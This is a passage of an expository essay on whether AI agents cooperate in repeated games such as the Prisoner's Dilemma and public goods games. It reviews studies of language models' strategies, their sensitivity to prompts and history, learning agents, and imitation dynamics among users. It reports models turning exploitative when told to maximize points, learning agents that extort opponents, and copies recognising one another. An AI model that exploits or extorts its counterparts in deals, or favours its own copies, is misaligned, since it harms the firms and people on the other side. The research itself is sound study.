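| 0.1 | 41% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 50% | none |

Assortment makes cooperation more stable and defection less stable. But according to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a Max Planck Society press release about the same study, too much repetition can reduce cooperation when assortment is already strong, because reciprocity can also protect defection from invasion.

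Many AI agents are copies of a few models, but a model's large market share does not by itself produce assortment. If 60% of agents run the same model and matching is random, copies and other agents both meet a copy 60% of the time, so r, the difference between the two rates, is zero. If firms using the model deal mainly with each other, so that copies meet copies 70% of the time, the other agents meet a copy 45% of the time and r is 0.25.

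Agents can also create assortment by choosing whom to keep playing with. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, one strategy stays with its copies and leaves ALLD players. When ALLD is common, defectors looking for a new partner mostly find each other, which lowers their payoffs. An agent can do this without any information about its opponent's identity, as long as it is free to leave.

Assortment by model helps cooperation only to the extent that the model determines the strategy. Two copies of the same model may play very differently if one is prompted to be aggressive and the other to be cooperative.

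### Language models facing copies of themselves

A language model can cooperate with its own copy without recognising it. A model that plays tit-for-tat against everyone will cooperate fully with itself because neither side defects first. Recognition requires the model to treat opponents differently depending on whether it takes them for copies.

This makes the available evidence hard to interpret. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how often 16 models cooperated with themselves and with each other. Most cooperated with other models about as often as with themselves, or less often. A mixture of TFT and ALLD players would produce the same pattern without any recognition, because the TFT players would cooperate fully with their copies and less with the ALLD players, who would defect against everyone.

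The same study matched 25 models with 13 fixed strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated with ALLC 100% of the time and much less with ALLD, as a reciprocal strategy would. TF1 and Collective Strategy, by contrast, defect against ALLC. On this test the models would count as good, at least over the rounds they played.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition directly in a repeated public goods game, where players contribute to a common pot that benefits all of them. Results from such a game may not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in a group of three or more, a player who withholds its contribution to punish one defector also hurts everyone else.

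A test in the Prisoner's Dilemma would separately vary whether the opponent is a copy and whether the model believes it is. If only the label matters, the model should treat a scripted tit-for-tat player differently when told that the player is a copy. If the model recognises copies by a handshake, changing one of a real copy's opening moves should make cooperation break down. If neither change has much effect, the copies cooperate because they behave alike.

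Whether a strategy recognises its own copies matters most when one model is very common. Suppose 60% of agents run a model that cooperates with its copies but ends up in mutual defection with everyone else, while the remaining agents cooperate among themselves. Agents running the model average 2.2 and the others 1.8, so selection favours the model, although everyone would earn 3 if both groups cooperated. If only 40% of agents ran it, the averages would be reversed and selection would favour the others.

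Recognition by label has the same weakness as Handshake, because a defector can claim to be a copy. Agents that can read each other's programs, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, could check the claim before the first move. Agents that see only moves or messages would have to rely on signals that others can learn to imitate, and a model update could change those signals for many copies at once.

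## Whether learned agents play fixed strategies within a match

Good, bad and ugly are labels for strategies, and a strategy is a rule that stays the same for the whole match. A program that a language model wrote in advance is such a rule, however complicated. But many agents have no such program. Some are models that choose each move from a prompt and the match history, and small changes to either can change the move. Others adjust their policies while they play. ALLC's payoff against such agents may not have a single value.

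### Inferring a rule from single decisions

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked five models what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. The prompt used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and labelled the moves L and R, without naming the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model answered each question 50 times, and its share of cooperative answers was treated as its probability of cooperating. The five probabilities give a complete memory-one strategy without the model having to play a match.

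The last two columns of the table follow from these probabilities, assuming long matches without noise, N = 100 and β = 0.1.

| Model | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD | ALLD earns against it | Odds of replacing ALLD rather than the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 18,000 : 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 2.18 | 11 : 1 |
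| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 2.72 | 1 : 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 3.00 | 1 : 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 1 : 15 |

All five models are good. GPT-4o plays Grim, whose type depends on its opening move, and it always opened with cooperation. Claude plays a rule called Forgiver, which defects only after the opponent has exploited it. But the five would fare very differently against defectors. GPT-4o would easily displace ALLD, while ALLD would usually displace Claude and GPT-5, because both return to cooperation every second round.

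Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of tournaments between the five inferred rules, for 15 versions of the experiment that varied the payoffs, the chance of stopping and one neutral phrase in the prompt. Claude won 12 of the 15 when the models also played against copies of themselves. None of the opponents in the standard version defects unconditionally, so Forgiver benefits from its leniency and never loses the 3 points per round that ALLD would take.

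A model that gives 50 identical answers may still have a small chance of answering differently, and for some of these rules that chance matters. If Gemini's true probability of cooperating after CC were 0.99, it would still cooperate in all 50 answers about 60% of the time. But because it returns to cooperation after only 2% of its own unpunished defections, its long-run cooperation with ALLC would drop from 100% to 67%, and it would be classified as ugly. The same error rate would lower Claude's cooperation only to 99%, because Claude returns to cooperation immediately. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic. With more random sampling, rare defections would be more likely, and models that seldom return to cooperation after defecting would look much less cooperative.

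### Repeating one's own last move

A reciprocator responds to its partner's last move, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) suggests that language models respond more to their own. Han, Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games, each model against a copy of itself. They compared how much the chance of cooperating changed with the partner's last move (reciprocity) and with the model's own last move (persistence). Persistence was larger in all five models, though only modestly so in Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen3, which cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

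Persistence changes the type in a simple way. Let h be the average of p_CC and p_DC, and d their difference, p_CC − p_DC. The formula for the share of cooperative rounds against ALLC then becomes

q = 1/2 + (h − 1/2)/(1 − d)

A player that ignores its own last move has d = 0, so q = h. As d grows, q moves away from one half. If h is 0.8, a player with d = 0 cooperates with ALLC in 80% of rounds. With d = 0.4, its two probabilities are 1 and 0.6, and it ends up always cooperating. If h is 0.2, the same increase in d reduces cooperation from 20% of rounds to zero. Persistence therefore moves a player closer to the good type if it leans towards cooperation, and closer to the bad type if it leans towards defection.

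It also makes short tests less reliable, since a player that mostly repeats itself can look good or bad for many rounds depending on its opening.

The larger problem is that a persistent player can keep cooperating with a partner that defects. Suppose a reciprocal player cooperates with probability 0.95 after its partner cooperated and 0.05 after it defected, while a persistent player cooperates with probabilities 0.98, 0.90, 0.38 and 0.30 after CC, CD, DC and DD (own move first). Both cooperate with ALLC in 95% of rounds, so both barely count as approximately good. But ALLD earns 1.2 per round against the reciprocal player and 4.0 against the persistent one. If persistence is as strong as Han and colleagues report, being a good type is even weaker evidence of resistance to defectors for learned agents than it is for the classic strategies.

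The estimates may overstate persistence, though. Each agent received an instruction saying it was cooperative or selfish, and the estimates combine games with different instructions. If half the agents always cooperated and half always defected, no agent would be reacting to anything, but in the combined data everyone who cooperated in one round would cooperate in the next, which would look like perfect persistence and no reciprocity. Something like this could well have happened with Qwen3, whose cooperation rate differed by 68 percentage points or more between the two instructions. Estimating persistence separately for each instruction would remove most of this problem.

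The comparison of 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected, which is close to TFT. These figures combine ten different games and many opponents, so they cannot replace a direct test either. A player that cooperated 92.8% of the time after each cooperative move would give ALLC a payoff of 2.78 and narrowly miss being approximately good, yet Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated with ALLC in every round.

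### One sentence in the prompt

Pal and colleagues asked their questions again with one sentence added to the prompt. The table shows the resulting types and classifies Grim-like rules by their usual opening move.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | good | good | good | good | good |
| "Play like a pro." | good | good | good | good | good |
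| "Maximize your own number of points." | bad | bad | bad | good | good |
| "Think about winning." | bad | bad | bad | good | good |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | bad | bad | bad | bad | good |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| any of four cooperative sentences | good | good | good | good | good |

Explicitly telling the models to maximize points turned three of the five from good to bad, even though the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. This is more worrying than the unsurprising result that models exploit an opponent when told to, because a firm would give roughly the same instruction to maximize points to an agent that buys or negotiates for it.

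No entry in the table is ugly, although most random memory-one strategies are. With these settings the models give almost the same answer every time, so their strategies are at one extreme or the other, depending on the instruction.

The effects of personas can be harder to predict than those of instructions about the goal. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so only when no payoff exceeded 1. Otherwise they cooperated more when told that they were cooperative.

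That was part of a test of whether the units of payoff matter. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the game unchanged. In the Moran process with exponential fitness, multiplying payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so the units affect the strength of selection but not the strategies. With the language models, the units affected the strategies too. Cooperation rates varied between 27% and 91% for Grok, 44% and 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano, and 37% and 45% for Claude Haiku, and they didn't change in a common direction across models.

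The language of the prompt also mattered, and within each model the effect of the units was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Part of this may come from the translations. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximize its reward, so the goal was unclear.

### How much history the model sees

A language model can use as many past rounds as its operator puts in the prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this number from 0 to 80 in *The Memory Curse*. Seven open-weight models played copies of themselves in four games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew.

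The Prisoner's Dilemma was the exception. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round when they could see at least one previous round. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell slowly, from 100% with one visible round to 85% with 80. Only GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell sharply, from 99% with one visible round to 36% with five and 12% with 40. With no visible history, cooperation ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 12B to 82% for Mistral-7B.

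The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. In a trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This suggests that old defections reduce cooperation because they remain in the prompt. ALLC never defects, so a match against it would fill the prompt with cooperative moves. A model could therefore pass the ALLC test with a long history and still stop cooperating against any opponent that occasionally defects.

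Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found this pattern in an older model, Llama 3, which was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated (ALLC). Observing it against ALLC would therefore be of almost no use in predicting how it treats an opponent that cooperates in 90% of rounds.

Asking a model to reason before it moves can also change how much it cooperates. Liu and colleagues ran the games with and without written reasoning, and cooperation usually declined less with longer histories when the models answered directly. The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B, which in one of the other games cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in 7% of rounds with it.

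A longer history can also change the form of the rule. Claude played Forgiver when Pal and colleagues showed the models one previous round. When they showed two, Claude was less forgiving and defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its opponent had exploited it in the round before that. The two rules behave identically against ALLC.

### How long the match will last

Both the theory and common sense imply that a player should cooperate less when the match is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues told the models that each round had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of being the last. Claude played exactly or almost exactly Forgiver at every setting, and Llama did the same with Grim. Gemini became less cooperative as that chance rose, and at 50% it opened with cooperation only 10 times out of 50.

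Gemini's answers show that a small chance of defection can change a player's long-run type. At a stopping probability of 20%, Gemini cooperated after CC in 49 of 50 trials and never after DC. A player with these probabilities eventually defects against ALLC and never cooperates again, so in the long run it is bad. But such matches last only five rounds on average. Gemini opened with cooperation in 60% of trials, so it would cooperate with ALLC in about 56% of rounds, which makes it ugly over a match of realistic length.

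A known last round has a different effect. When Pal and colleagues had the models play each other for exactly ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated throughout. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. Its opponents had made the same moves as ALLC, so ALLC would also earn 27 points against it out of a possible 30. That is 2.7 per round, so a single move would leave GPT-5 just short of approximately good. In the comparison of 25 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the tenth round.

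*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tests how the ending probability affects which strategies survive selection. It reports seven tournaments, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. Six of these started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After every agent had played every other, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. This happened four times per tournament. The table shows the three tournaments that used the newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, and differed only in ending probability.

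| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperates | GPT-4o Mini cooperates | Gemini copies at the end | GPT-4o Mini copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When each round has a 75% chance of ending the match, matches last 1.3 rounds on average, which is too short for any partner strategy to exist. Gemini switched to almost constant defection and took over two thirds of the population. GPT-4o Mini cooperated even more than before and died out. The other eight survivors all played Suspicious TFT, which behaves like ALLD as long as its opponent defects. The same model can therefore play fairly cooperatively in one setting and practically as ALLD in another when only a number in the prompt changes.

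At 25%, no strategy gained or lost a copy, but rounding may have hidden real differences in payoff. Payne and Alloui-Cros, who describe this result as a remarkably stable balance, multiplied each strategy's copies by the square of its relative payoff and rounded to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore kept two unless its payoff was at least 12% above average or more than 13% below it. They also ran each tournament only once, so even the clear outcome at 75% depends on one sequence of matches.

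*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that language models performed about as well as the best classic strategies in a tournament with longer matches and a much larger field, 240 classic strategies in all. As with Forgiver, a high tournament score does not measure how well a model would do once copies of it became common.

### Whether a model has one type

Llama 3.3 70B appears in three of these studies, so its play can be compared across them. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and its strategy was of the good type. In Liu and colleagues' games, it cooperated with its copies in at least 99.9% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma at every history length from one round to 80. But in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, it cooperated in only 14% of rounds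 after its opponent had cooperated and in 22% after its opponent had defected. If it played that way against ALLC, ALLC would earn 0.43 per round.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The third study used more random sampling and an announced length of ten rounds, and it combined the Prisoner's Dilemma with other games. Liu and colleagues told the models to aim for long-term rewards. It is hard to say which difference mattered most, but no single type fits all three results.

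A model's provider does not reliably predict its type either. In the third study, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. By these figures, a firm that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would see defection roughly double, from 50% to 94%, which is a drastic change for an agent with ongoing business relationships. The figures do not support the study's warning that the new model would defect 33 times as often. The newer and larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so the effects of size and generation are hard to separate. The most advanced models also played only one match per combination of game and opponent.

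A model given the same prompt can choose differently depending on what it infers about its opponent. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that models that seemed to favour their own copies were responding to how closely the other player's choices matched their own. A stranger whose choices correlated with the model's got as much cooperation as a copy. ALLC cooperates whatever the model does, so a model that cooperates only because it expects its opponent to mirror its choice would have a reason to defect against ALLC, but would still cooperate fully with its copies.

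### Agents that learn while they play

The language models in these experiments keep the same weights throughout a match and can adapt only through the history in the prompt. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can change the policy itself by raising the probability of moves that led to high payoffs. Two agents that do this independently usually end up defecting. At the start, each cooperates at random about half the time, whatever the other did. Against such an opponent, cooperation earns 1.5 per round and defection earns 3, so both agents learn to defect before either has learned to punish defection.

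Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed a way out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, known as LOLA. An ordinary learner with policy parameters θ₁ tries to increase its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) while treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

where the added term is the step that the opponent is about to take to improve its own payoff V₂, and η is the size of that step. Since V₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can choose a policy that makes cooperation the more profitable direction for its opponent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA learners arrived at play resembling TFT.

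An agent can also use this foresight to exploit its opponent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treated a whole series of matches as one long game and trained an agent, M-FOS, to maximize its total payoff over the series. M-FOS needs no information about how its opponent learns. It learned the kind of extortion Press and Dyson had described when playing simple learners, and reached cooperation with another M-FOS agent.

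Later work explains how extortion and cooperation can come from the same ability. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained agents that see a long record of past play, including signs of how the other agent is learning. An agent trained against simple learners scores higher by extorting them. When two such agents meet, each tries to push the other into cooperating, and both become more cooperative. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) obtained a similar effect without assuming how opponents learn. Its agents trained against varied opponents and learned to adapt to each one within a match. This made them open to extortion themselves, which again led to mutual cooperation.

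This does not make these agents good in Chen and Fu's sense. ALLC does not learn, so other agents cannot shape its behavior, and the most profitable reply to it is to defect. Any agent that maximizes its own payoff and experiments enough will eventually discover this, even if it cooperates fully with other learners. Its apparent type then depends on the length of the match. Suppose an agent cooperates for 20 rounds before it finds out that ALLC never retaliates, then defects for the rest of the match. ALLC earns 1.2 per round in a 50-round match, which makes the agent ugly, and 0.06 in a 1,000-round match, which makes it approximately bad.

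An agent may also adapt by working out which strategy it is facing. The Bayesian agent, one of the classic players in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, assigns probabilities to four strategies (TFT, Grim, ALLC and ALLD), updates them after each move and plays the best reply to the most likely one. In the tournament with newer models and a 10% ending probability, it grew from two copies to seven, more than any other strategy, but it died out when the ending probability was 75%. Whether this agent is good depends on its initial beliefs. While both players cooperate, TFT, Grim and ALLC all make the same moves, so their relative probabilities never change. The agent therefore cooperates with ALLC forever if it initially thinks TFT is more likely than ALLC, and defects if it initially believes the opposite.

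Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a different goal in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values another player's payoff as well as its own, but only to the extent that it infers from the other player's behavior that the other player does the same. In evolutionary competition, it outperformed standard fixed strategies and sustained cooperation over a wider range of games and noise levels. It has no motive to exploit ALLC as long as it believes ALLC is a fellow reciprocator, and a match without defections gives it no evidence to the contrary. It might judge ALLC differently after watching ALLC cooperate with a known defector.

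### Which agents can have a type

A language model plays a fixed strategy if its weights, prompt and settings stay the same and it carries nothing over from one match to the next, because it then has a fixed probability of cooperating after each history. This strategy usually depends on more than the last round, so the formula for q may not apply, but one can still measure what ALLC earns against it over matches of a given length. The type belongs to the whole configuration of weights, prompt and settings. Changing the stated goal, the visible history or the ending probability can produce a different strategy with a different type, and a selection model should count the two as separate strategies even if they use the same weights.

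A learner that starts afresh in every match can have a type in the same way, provided that the description includes the match length. If it keeps what it has learned, its type can change between matches. ALLC might then face a good agent in one match and a bad one in a later match, and an average over the two would not accurately describe the agent in either.

As with the classic strategies, even a well-measured type predicts only how an agent behaves towards opponents that keep cooperating. Tests against other opponents, such as ALLD or TFT with noise, need to use the same prompt and history window that the model will have when deployed.

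## How agents are replaced and imitated in a shared deployment

Suppose a company's purchasing agent keeps losing money to its suppliers' agents. In a Moran process, a copy of a more successful agent would eventually replace it. In a real deployment, someone has to notice the losses and change the agent. The company might rewrite the prompt or switch to another model, or the provider might release an update that changes the agent for all its customers.

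| | Moran process | Shared deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who copies whom | newcomers copy agents in proportion to fitness | users copy other users, firms copy competitors, and providers decide for all their customers |
| Which payoff counts | the average over all matches | whatever the person deciding can see |
| What the copy inherits | the exact strategy | a model and a prompt, which may produce a different strategy |
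| Where new strategies come from | random draws from a fixed pool | training, and prompts that people or models rewrite |
| How many agents change at once | one | anything from one agent to every copy of a model |

Some of these differences hardly affect the earlier results, while others overturn them.

### Imitation instead of reproduction

Replacing reproduction with imitation makes little difference by itself. In a common model of imitation, a user picks another user at random and copies that user's setup with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × the other's payoff advantage)). When both A and B agents are present, the odds that the next change adds an A rather than removes one are exp(β × A's payoff advantage), the same as in the Moran process with exponential fitness. The fixation probabilities are therefore also the same, and only the speed differs, as long as users revise their setups one at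 a time and compare accurate averages.

Whom users compare themselves with matters more. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts zero, two or four units into a common fund. If the fund holds less than 120 units at the end, all six lose their remaining units with a known probability. Unless that loss is certain, players who contribute less than others in their group can expect to earn more than those others, whether or not the fund reaches 120 units.

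Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would last if players imitated each other and newcomers were rare. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round. At a 90% risk of loss, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This model nearly always contributed exactly its share when playing with copies of itself. The switch happened at a population of only seven or eight, although the winner also changed under weak selection or when one of the models was missing from the pool.

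The two-player formula has the same property, because earnings against copies don't count in a population of two. Similarly, a firm that compares its agent only with the agents it deals with would copy any defector that beat its agent. If it looked at its whole industry, it could notice that firms whose agents cooperate with each other earn more.

### Judging by recent results

Users may also judge an agent by its latest deal, since few can calculate an average over every match. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) simulated 100 players in a repeated donation game who imitated each other based on either their average payoffs or their last-round payoffs. When cooperation gave the opponent three times what the player gave up, players cooperated 52% of the time with average payoffs and 37% with last-round payoffs. When the opponent received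 ten times as much as the player gave up, the rates were 98% and 51%.

Short memory harms forgiving strategies most. Suppose cooperation costs 1 and gives the opponent 10, and a population of reciprocators forgives 70% of defections. Over a long match, the reciprocators average 9 and an ALLD player averages only 7. But in 70% of rounds the ALLD player earns 10, more than the reciprocators' 9. If players always copy whoever did better in the last round, reciprocators can resist ALLD only if they forgive less than half of defections, however valuable cooperation is.

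When players remembered payoffs from only two or three rounds, cooperation was close to the level reached with averages over all rounds. A firm would therefore not need perfect records, but it should avoid switching agents because of a single result. Stronger selection increased cooperation when players compared average payoffs and reduced it when they compared payoffs from the last round.

### 512 users and three group dilemmas

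Willis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who tell each other which model and instructions they use and how well they are doing. Each of the 512 users has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. For each of three 20-round games and each combination of model and attitude, the model wrote 512 strategies in plain English and translated them into code, for a total of 9,216 programs.

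- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes one unit. Everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows. If everyone shows restraint, the stock recovers fully, while if everyone harvests intensively, it is gone after one round.

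Users play in random groups of 4 or 64. After at least four games each, every user picks another at random and may copy that user's model and attitude, following the imitation rule above. Payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is 1, so even the largest possible payoff difference raises the chance of copying from 50% to only 73%. Each user's model and attitude also have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. A user whose model or attitude changes draws a new program from the matching set, so users copy a general approach rather than a particular strategy.

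The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs per condition. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest possible (100%).

| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
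| Common pool | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

The 23% welfare for collective risk is below the 24% that a group of 64 would get if nobody ever contributed. Contributing nothing scores above 0% because welfare is lowest when contributions fall just one short of the threshold and are wasted. The few contributions that users made therefore achieved nothing on average.

Selection clearly favoured the Selfish attitude in large groups, since random changes alone would leave half the users Selfish. Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini became the most common setup in the public goods game, with 65% of users, and in the collective risk game, with 80%. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 led in the common pool game with 38%. In small groups, selection favoured the Selfish attitude in two of the three games, but welfare stayed much higher.

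The results barely changed when users played four times as many games per generation. Quadrupling β lowered welfare in the public goods game from 65% to 49% in small groups and from 4% to 1% in large ones. Cutting β to a quarter of its original value raised welfare to 71% in small groups and 19% in large ones. Users in this game therefore did better collectively when they paid less attention to who was earning more.

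Willis and colleagues attribute the better outcomes in small groups to group selection, since some small groups contain only Collective users by chance and earn a lot. Random grouping alone can't explain the result, because if every public goods player either always or never contributed, those who never did would average at least 0.5 more per round in groups of four, whatever the mix of the two. Some programs must have contributed more when others did, which let cooperative groups avoid supporting defectors.

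Group size also changed the temptation to defect. Because the multiplier was always two, a contributor in the public goods game got back half of each unit contributed in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the greater difficulty of reciprocating in a large group. Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would keep the contributor's return at one half and show how much of the collapse remained.

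The simulation also leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty. It shows where imitation leads, but not how long that takes. If users reconsidered their setup once a month, 2,000 generations would take about 167 years, and providers would have replaced all three models many times by then.

### Why reciprocity fails in anonymous groups

In a two-player game, tit-for-tat (TFT) can punish its opponent by defecting. In these group games, players see only how many others cooperated in the last round, not which ones, so any retaliation harms the other cooperators as much as the defector.

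In the public goods game with four players, a defector gains 0.5 per round and loses 0.5 for each other player who stops contributing in response, so defection becomes unprofitable only if at least two of the three others stop. In a group of 64, the defector gains 0.97 and loses 0.03 for each player who stops, so at least 32 others have to react to a drop from 63 contributors to 62.

A rule strict enough to do this would be very fragile. Suppose 95% of users contribute only as long as everyone else does, and the rest always defect. Then 81% of groups of four contain no defector and can keep cooperating, but only 4% of groups of 64 can. Under a more tolerant rule, such as contributing when at least half of the others do, cooperation would continue despite a few defectors, but they would benefit from the others' contributions without making any.

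In four-player public goods games, the Collective programs from Claude and GPT were closest to a rule of contributing if at least one of the other three players had contributed, while Gemini's were closest to contributing only if all three had.

A natural group version of the ALLC test is to surround an agent with players who always contribute. All of these rules would pass and count as good. A rival is also easy to find, since a player who never contributes can't earn less than anyone else in its public goods group. The partner type is much harder to carry over to groups, because it depends on making defection unprofitable for one particular opponent.

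This may explain much of the contrast with the two-player tests in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), where cooperative strategies usually prevailed among 12 agents. The two-player results are more relevant to agents that negotiate repeatedly with identifiable partners, and the group results to agents that share a resource anonymously, such as an online service that slows down for everyone when too many agents use it heavily.

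### Selection or the model's own tendencies

When a language model writes the new strategies, behaviour can change over generations even if success plays no role. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, suggest that a new generation in their donation game could represent users replacing agents that do badly, or providers giving those agents new prompts or models. The better-performing half of the 12 agents survives each generation and advises the newcomers that replace the rest. No agent meets the same partner twice, so each must rely on its partner's record with others.

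The change in average donations from one generation to the next then has two parts. Let x be the average donation of the old generation, s that of its surviving half and n that of the newcomers. If the survivors keep donating as before, the change is

(s + n)/2 − x = (s − x) + (n − s)/2

The first term is due to selection and the second to how the model writes strategies. If every agent in one generation donates 50% of its resources, the survivors continue to do so, and the newcomers donate 58%, the average rises by four points with no contribution from selection. Vallinder and Hughes found that newcomers were often more generous than survivors in their best run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but often less generous with GPT-4o.

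Chance also played a large part in these experiments with models from 2024. Cooperation took hold in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation donated 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

A control could choose the survivors at random, which would make the first term zero on average. It would also have to hide or shuffle the survivors' scores, because the newcomers' prompt listed them and described the survivors as the best performers, which could lead the model itself to favour the more successful strategies.

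In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differ only in their system prompts solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. In one market it pays a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other it pays one unit for every token it writes. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new agent replaces it, using Claude's variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. A control without selection has no money, and two randomly chosen agents per round are replaced by agents using variations on random prompts.

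| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points with fines and by 29 points without selection. About half the improvement could reflect Claude's tendency to write more elaborate prompts, although with only ten runs per condition, the rise without selection might also be due to chance. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against this tendency and outweighed it.

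The agents did not know the rules or their own results, so strategic behaviour cannot explain the changes. The market with token charges did not reward wrong answers either. Accuracy fell because agents that write less also calculate less carefully. Firms could also change how cooperative their agents are unintentionally, by selecting for a trait linked to cooperation. The length of an agent's reasoning is one candidate, since Liu and colleagues found that cooperation usually declined less with long histories when models answered without writing out their reasoning.

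*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is closer to Chen and Fu's setting. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on different networks, with strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts evolved over 100 generations by copying and mutation. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, but French populations fluctuated most and Hindi populations drifted towards defection. The game was the same in every language, so the difference may arise because GPT-4o alters Hindi prompts differently from English ones. Repeating the experiment without selection in each language would test this.

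Cooperation also depended on the network. It was highest where a few agents had many connections and most had few. It swung between extremes where every agent was connected to every other, as Chen and Fu assume, and where all agents were connected only to a single central one. More cooperative agents tended to be more successful on most of the networks, but not on these two.

### Agents that copy each other directly

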